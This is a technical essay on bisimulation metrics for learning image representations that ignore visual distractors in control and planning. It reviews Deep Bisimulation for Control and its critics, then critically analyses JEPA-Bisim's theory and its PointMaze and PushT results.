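Recolouring the canvas in PushT changes the image but not how the block responds to a push. A planner could still work with the new colour if its encoder gave both versions of the scene the same latent. Bisimulation defines whether two states are equivalent based on their rewards and the states they lead to, regardless of appearance.

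### A distance built from rewards and transitions

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This all-or-nothing relation is fragile, because even a tiny difference in reward separates two states. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup therefore replaced it with a distance in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which first appeared in 2004. A common version is

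$$d(x, x') = \max_a \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|R(x,a) - R(x',a)\big| + c\, W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x',a)\big) \Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of next states, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next states. The definition of $d$ is recursive, and one can compute $d$ by starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly.

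Suppose the block lies in the same place on a pale table and on a dark one, and $c = 0.9$. Say we initially guess that any two states differing only in the table are 7 apart. The rewards are equal, so the first term is zero. Whatever the robot does, the next two states also differ only in the table, so the new estimate is $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. The one after that is 5.67, and the estimates keep shrinking towards zero, so the metric treats the two states as the same.

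A block stuck at its goal earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a block stuck elsewhere earns nothing. The formula gives the distance between these two states as $d = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,d$, so $d = 1$. All of this distance comes from the reward term, because the transition term only carries differences back from later states to earlier ones.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The metric came into use against visual distractors with Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, which introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC trains an encoder so that distances between latents match bisimulation distances. Finding the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC uses the actions that the agent's current policy takes. For two recorded states $i$ and $j$, the encoder's loss is

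$$J = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The predictor $\hat P$ outputs a Gaussian, so DBC uses $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. DBC trains the policy, the encoder and the predictor in turn. It uses the predictor only to shape the encoder, not to plan.

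On control tasks with plain backgrounds, a model that reconstructs images generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than reconstruction or contrastive learning. A DBC agent trained with moving coloured circles in the background also worked when natural videos replaced them. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average before an episode ended. An agent that learned directly from pixels covered 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which predicts the reward and the next latent but does not match distances, covered 107. However, DeepMDP's collisions were less severe. Each driving result is an average of only three training runs.

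*Bisimulation metric for Model Predictive Control* (2024) added a bisimulation loss to a TD-MPC-style planner. With videos playing in the background, the planner outperformed TD-MPC on all five tasks tested. It still learns from rewards, so it does not plan toward goal images.

### Criticisms of the metric loss

Rewards limit how far apart states can be. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, wrote the metric with separate weights, $c_R$ for rewards and $c_T$ for transitions, and proved that no two states can be farther apart than

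$$\frac{c_R}{1 - c_T}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

If the policy's actions bring nearly the same reward everywhere, the distances used by DBC shrink towards zero. This often happens early in training when rewards are rare, and the encoder may then merge states whose differences matter later. The latents can also grow without limit if the learned predictor keeps placing next states farther apart than current ones.

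Both problems appeared in practice. DBC struggled on a pole-balancing task that rewarded only 1% of the usual range of angles, although an ordinary agent without a bisimulation loss solved it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong capped the length of the latents and added a reward for visiting states where the predictor was inaccurate. They also added an inverse-dynamics loss, which gives the encoder something to preserve when rewards are uninformative. With these changes, their agent learned a sparse-reward task with video backgrounds, while DBC made no progress on it.

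*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the sparse rewards in the metric with predicted ones. It proves that the distances do not all become zero, assuming the prediction errors have some variance. But distances based on prediction errors may not reflect what matters for the task.

Even when rewards are informative, it is unclear how much the metric loss helps. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) added DBC's loss to an agent that already used image augmentation. Performance got worse on three of six tasks with distractors, although the paper's corrected versions of the loss did better. A simple baseline in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) learned useful representations despite background distractors, without using a metric loss, a contrastive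 loss, augmentation or a world model.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which tested five metric-learning methods in 370 task configurations. It measured both returns and how well each encoder filtered out noise. When the encoder was trained with the metric loss alone, to isolate its effect, the loss improved noise filtering only marginally. Much of the success of one of the best methods came from predicting its own next latent and normalising its features. DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, was a surprisingly strong baseline.

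Freed and colleagues avoid distances. Their model compares two predictions of the next latent, one made from the current latent and the other from the full history of images and actions. If the second prediction is better, the current latent is missing something it needs. They prove that if the encoder can eliminate this gap and predict rewards perfectly, its grouping of histories is a bisimulation. But an encoder that keeps every detail of every image also satisfies this condition, because a relation that treats every state as different is a bisimulation too. The latent's limited capacity, which they enforce by adding fixed noise to a vector of fixed length, is what pushes the encoder to discard backgrounds.

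### How JEPA-Bisim works

Goal-image planners such as DINO-WM have no rewards, so a bisimulation loss for them can't include the reward term that DBC uses to separate states. JEPA-Bisim, by Toso and colleagues, tries to apply such a loss on top of frozen features.

DINOv2 first encodes the image as $z$, which has 196 patches of 384 numbers each. A small trainable network $h$ then reduces each patch to 32 numbers, using the same weights for every patch. The result, $w = h(z)$, has 6,272 entries instead of about 75,000. A transformer $T$ predicts the next $w$ from recent latents and actions, and the planner uses $w$ in its goal cost.

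The dynamics loss is the usual prediction loss, applied to $w$. The bisimulation loss compares states from different trajectories. A memory holds 1,000 earlier latents, of which the loss uses 200 at a time. For two latents $w$ and $w'$ with recorded actions $a$ and $a'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bisim}} = \Big( \lVert w - w' \rVert_2 - \gamma \,\lVert T(w, a) - T(w', a') \rVert_2 \Big)^2.$$

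This is DBC's loss without the reward term. Both losses are zero if every image gets the same latent, so JEPA-Bisim also needs an anti-collapse regulariser. Training starts with VICReg. But VICReg might preserve the background, because the first principal component of the DINOv2 features in PointMaze mostly reflects background and layout. After a warm-up of 50 epochs in the example that Toso and colleagues describe, they switch to a version that works on principal components. With the variances sorted from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, its variance term is

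$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{n - 1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \Big[ \max\big(0,\; \sigma_{\min} - \sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}\,\big) \Big]^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of components. A second term penalises covariance between components. Leaving out $\lambda_1$ is supposed to let the encoder discard the background.

Whether it can do so depends on when the components are computed. If they are recomputed for every batch, as the main text of the paper describes, leaving out the first has no real effect. The first component has the largest variance by definition, so it passes the threshold whenever the second does. The covariance term is also always zero, because a batch's principal components are uncorrelated within that batch. The appendix instead mentions a single principal component analysis, which would fix the directions. The background direction could then shrink to nothing, provided it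 was the leading one at the time of the analysis.

The appendix shows the effect for three maze states on three backgrounds. The background separates images of the same state in the DINOv2 features, and it still does after 50 epochs of training with ordinary VICReg. After 40 more epochs with the new regulariser, images of the same state lie closer together. The comparison does not include 40 more epochs of ordinary VICReg, so longer training could account for some of the improvement.

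### Results on PointMaze

Toso and colleagues trained on 2,000 random trajectories and changed the background only during testing. They also tested with two coloured dots that moved around the maze without touching the ball. The planner used CEM with a horizon of five steps and replanned after every action.

For comparison, a version of DINO-WM was trained with domain randomisation, which varies the appearance of the training scenes. In this version, 40% of the trajectories had new background colours or gradients, each fixed throughout its trajectory. JEPA-Bisim was also trained on two other pretrained encoders, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, and with an image encoder learned from scratch.

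Each reported result is a percentage loss relative to the same model's success rate on the original background. A negative mean loss is an improvement. The table converts these losses into successful episodes out of 50.

| Model | Original | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 40 | 36 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 39 | 21.5% |
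| DINO-WM, randomised | 41 | 41 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 41 | 7.8% |
| JEPA-Bisim, DINOv2 | 39 | 40 | 38 | 43 | 39 | 41 | −3.1% |
| JEPA-Bisim, iBOT | 36 | 35 | 37 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim, SimDINOv2 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 18 | 3.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim, from scratch | 34 | 22 | 35 | 13 | 18 | 32 | 29.4% |

DINO-WM lost between 10% and 40% of its success on new backgrounds but only 2.5% with moving dots. With 50 episodes per condition, two success rates have to differ by roughly eight to ten episodes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The losses of 12 and 16 episodes under the two large changes exceed this. The loss of ten with the colour gradient is borderline, and the losses of four after the slight change and one with moving dots could easily be chance.

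JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 15 more episodes than DINO-WM under each of the large changes, which is strong evidence that it handles them better. Its advantage over DINO-WM with domain randomisation is much less certain. Its nine-episode lead after the large colour change is borderline evidence, and its seven-episode lead with the large gradient is too small to rule out chance. Over all five altered conditions, it succeeded in 201 of 250 episodes and randomised DINO-WM in 189, a difference that chance could also explain. The large gradient was outside the range of backgrounds used for randomisation, so a wider range might have closed the remaining gap. None of these comparisons accounts for variation between training runs.

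Lengthening the planner's horizon from 5 to 15 steps raised JEPA-Bisim's success on the original background from 78% to 94%. Neither the slight colour change nor the gradient affected success as much.

### Results on PushT

For PushT, Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 samples. DINO-WM succeeded in 48% of episodes with the original background, far below the 90% that Zhou and colleagues measured after training it on their full dataset. The table again gives successful episodes out of 50.

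| Model | Original | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving distractors | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 24 | 19 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 47.6% |
| JEPA-Bisim | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 7.8% |

The mean losses make the gap between the models look larger than it is, because JEPA-Bisim started lower. After the slight change, DINO-WM had lost 21% of its successes and JEPA-Bisim had lost none, but DINO-WM still solved one more episode. The same happened with the colour gradient. On the original background, JEPA-Bisim's success rate was 36% and DINO-WM's was 48%, but the difference of six episodes is within sampling error.

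The drops in DINO-WM's success rate under the two large changes and with moving distractors are too big to be chance. JEPA-Bisim's lead of nine episodes in two of these conditions is borderline, and its lead of four with the large gradient is not significant. Over all altered conditions, JEPA-Bisim solved 83 of 250 episodes and DINO-WM solved 63, a gap barely large enough to suggest a real difference. The results support the claim that JEPA-Bisim is more robust than DINO-WM when both are trained on little data, but they don't show whether the advantage would persist with the full dataset.

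Moving distractors barely affected DINO-WM on PointMaze but did the most damage on PushT, so a distractor's speed doesn't determine how much it harms planning. Toso and colleagues attribute DINO-WM's failures to JEPAs' preference for slow features. But DINO-WM's DINOv2 encoder is frozen and the backgrounds changed only after training, so the tests measure the effect of appearance shift, not feature suppression.

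### What separates states without rewards?

The paper defines its metric with a reward term and then removes that term, leaving

$$d(z, z') = \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid z),\, P(\cdot \mid z')\big).$$

Toso and colleagues argue that transitions alone still define a meaningful equivalence, because states that evolve similarly end up close together. Their argument depends on which distance $W_1$ uses to compare next states, but the definition doesn't specify one.

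In the standard definition, $W_1$ uses $d$ itself. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. The average distance between next states can't exceed $D$, so without rewards $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma$ is less than one, $D$ must be zero if it is finite. All states are then equivalent, including those with the block in different places. The limit that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved gives the same result, because $c_R = 0$ without rewards. In the earlier example, once the reward of 1 is removed, the distance between the two stuck blocks has to satisfy $d = 0.9\,d$, so it is also zero.

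The proof in the paper's appendix uses this standard version, since it places the distributions of next states in a space whose distance is $d$. The theorem it supports concerns the expected total goal cost $J_T$ over $T$ steps under a fixed policy. It assumes that distances between latents match $d$ to within $\varepsilon$ and that no latent is longer than $H$, and concludes that

$$|J_T(z) - J_T(z')| \le 8HT\, d(z, z').$$

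The last step of the proof also assumes that $\varepsilon \le d(z, z')$. If $d$ is zero everywhere, $\varepsilon$ must also be zero, and the encoder must map every image to the same latent. The theorem still holds but is useless, because every plan has the same cost.

The extra assumption would be a problem even for a metric that separated different block positions. Two scenes that differ only in background should have $d = 0$, so the theorem covers them only if the encoder already gives them identical latents, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

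$W_1$ could instead measure distances between DINOv2 features. The metric would no longer be zero everywhere, but it would depend on the background, because a scene on a pale table leads to more scenes on a pale table, whose features differ from those of scenes on a dark table. The appendix's proof would also no longer apply as written.

The training loss compares distances between the small latents $w$ and has a similar weakness. Suppose two scenes stay still and their latents are a distance $D$ apart. An accurate predictor leaves both latents unchanged, so the bisimulation loss is $(1-\gamma)^2 D^2$. This penalty is the same whether the scenes differ in the colour of the table or the angle of the block, so the loss shrinks all lasting differences, whether or not they matter.

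Drawing the two actions independently also causes a problem when both latents represent the same state. If the actions differ, the distance between the latents is zero but the distance between the predictions is not, so the loss favours latents on which actions have little effect. The formal metric avoids this by comparing whole distributions of next states. Luo and colleagues point out that MICo, an earlier metric based on sampled states, generally gives a nonzero distance to two observations that differ only in noise, unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

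The regulariser therefore probably determines which information the latents keep. It forces the latents to vary, and the ball provides most of the visible variation in the PointMaze training data, where the background is constant. LeWM's latents contain the agent's position on plain backgrounds for much the same reason. This would explain why JEPA-Bisim can plan at all, but not why it still works on new backgrounds.

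To support leaving out rewards, Toso and colleagues trained a reward predictor alongside the model and found that its error quickly fell almost to zero. They concluded that rewards add little to what the transitions provide. But a small error shows only that the reward is easy to predict, and such a reward can still separate states that the transition term would merge. A direct test would compare planning with and without the reward term in the bisimulation loss.

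### Learning to ignore a background that was never in the training data

JEPA-Bisim trains on a single background, so its bisimulation loss never compares two images of the same state on different backgrounds. Its tolerance of new backgrounds must come from something else.

Pretrained features are one likely source of this robustness to background changes. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch, the number of successful episodes fell from 34 to 13 after the large colour change, even though they kept the bisimulation loss. With iBOT's features, no background change altered the result by more than one episode. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM uses the same DINOv2 features and still failed on the large changes.

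Shrinking the latent may account for the rest. With only 32 numbers per patch, the small network has to combine or discard many of DINOv2's features, possibly including those that respond to new backgrounds. The smaller latent may also give more weight to proprioception, which the predictor receives as ten additional numbers and which the background doesn't affect. A model with the small network and the regulariser but without the bisimulation loss would isolate the effect of that loss, but neither results table includes one. An untrained small network would be another useful control, since the trained one's learning rate was a twentieth of the predictor's.

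Domain randomisation gives more direct evidence about backgrounds because the model trains on several of them. This carries little risk of feature suppression when the features are frozen. But JEPA-Bisim's small network is trainable, so randomised backgrounds could give its regulariser an easy source of variation to preserve.

Matched pairs of images would avoid this problem. A simulator can draw the same arrangement of objects on two tables, and a loss can then require both images to have the same latent. Zhu and colleagues used matched trajectories in a similar way to adapt RePo to new scenes. Such a loss specifies exactly which difference to ignore, and the bisimulation loss can't do that without rewards. However, the latent might still change with kinds of background that are missing from the pairs.

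### Restoring the reward

Adding rewards to JEPA-Bisim would help its metric separate different block positions while still merging different backgrounds. Training on reward labels can also preserve an unpredictable cue that a prediction loss discards. But someone has to supply the labels, and the resulting latent is specific to the rewarded task.

Zhang and colleagues prove that DBC's latent contains every feature that influences the current or future training reward. It can therefore be used for a new task whose reward depends only on those features. In their experiments, an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running. They expect the same encoder to fail at picking up objects, because objects have no effect on a walking reward.

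A goal-image planner is supposed to handle goals its designers did not specify in advance. Training the model with rewards for reaching many different arrangements of the block could preserve the block's position and angle without committing the model to one goal. The designers would still need a way to recognise that two images show the same arrangement on different tables. In simulation, they can compare the block's coordinates, but with real recordings, recognising the same arrangement is the problem the encoder was meant to solve.

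Distances between states could be based on actions instead of rewards, and robot recordings already contain actions. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a bisimulation-like metric from information about which action the agent took, and extends it through time without requiring a fixed number of steps to be chosen. This would separate states that differ in what the agent can control, but it might miss a cue that affects only whether the task succeeds. The simplest version for JEPA-Bisim would be the inverse-dynamics loss that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added to DBC.
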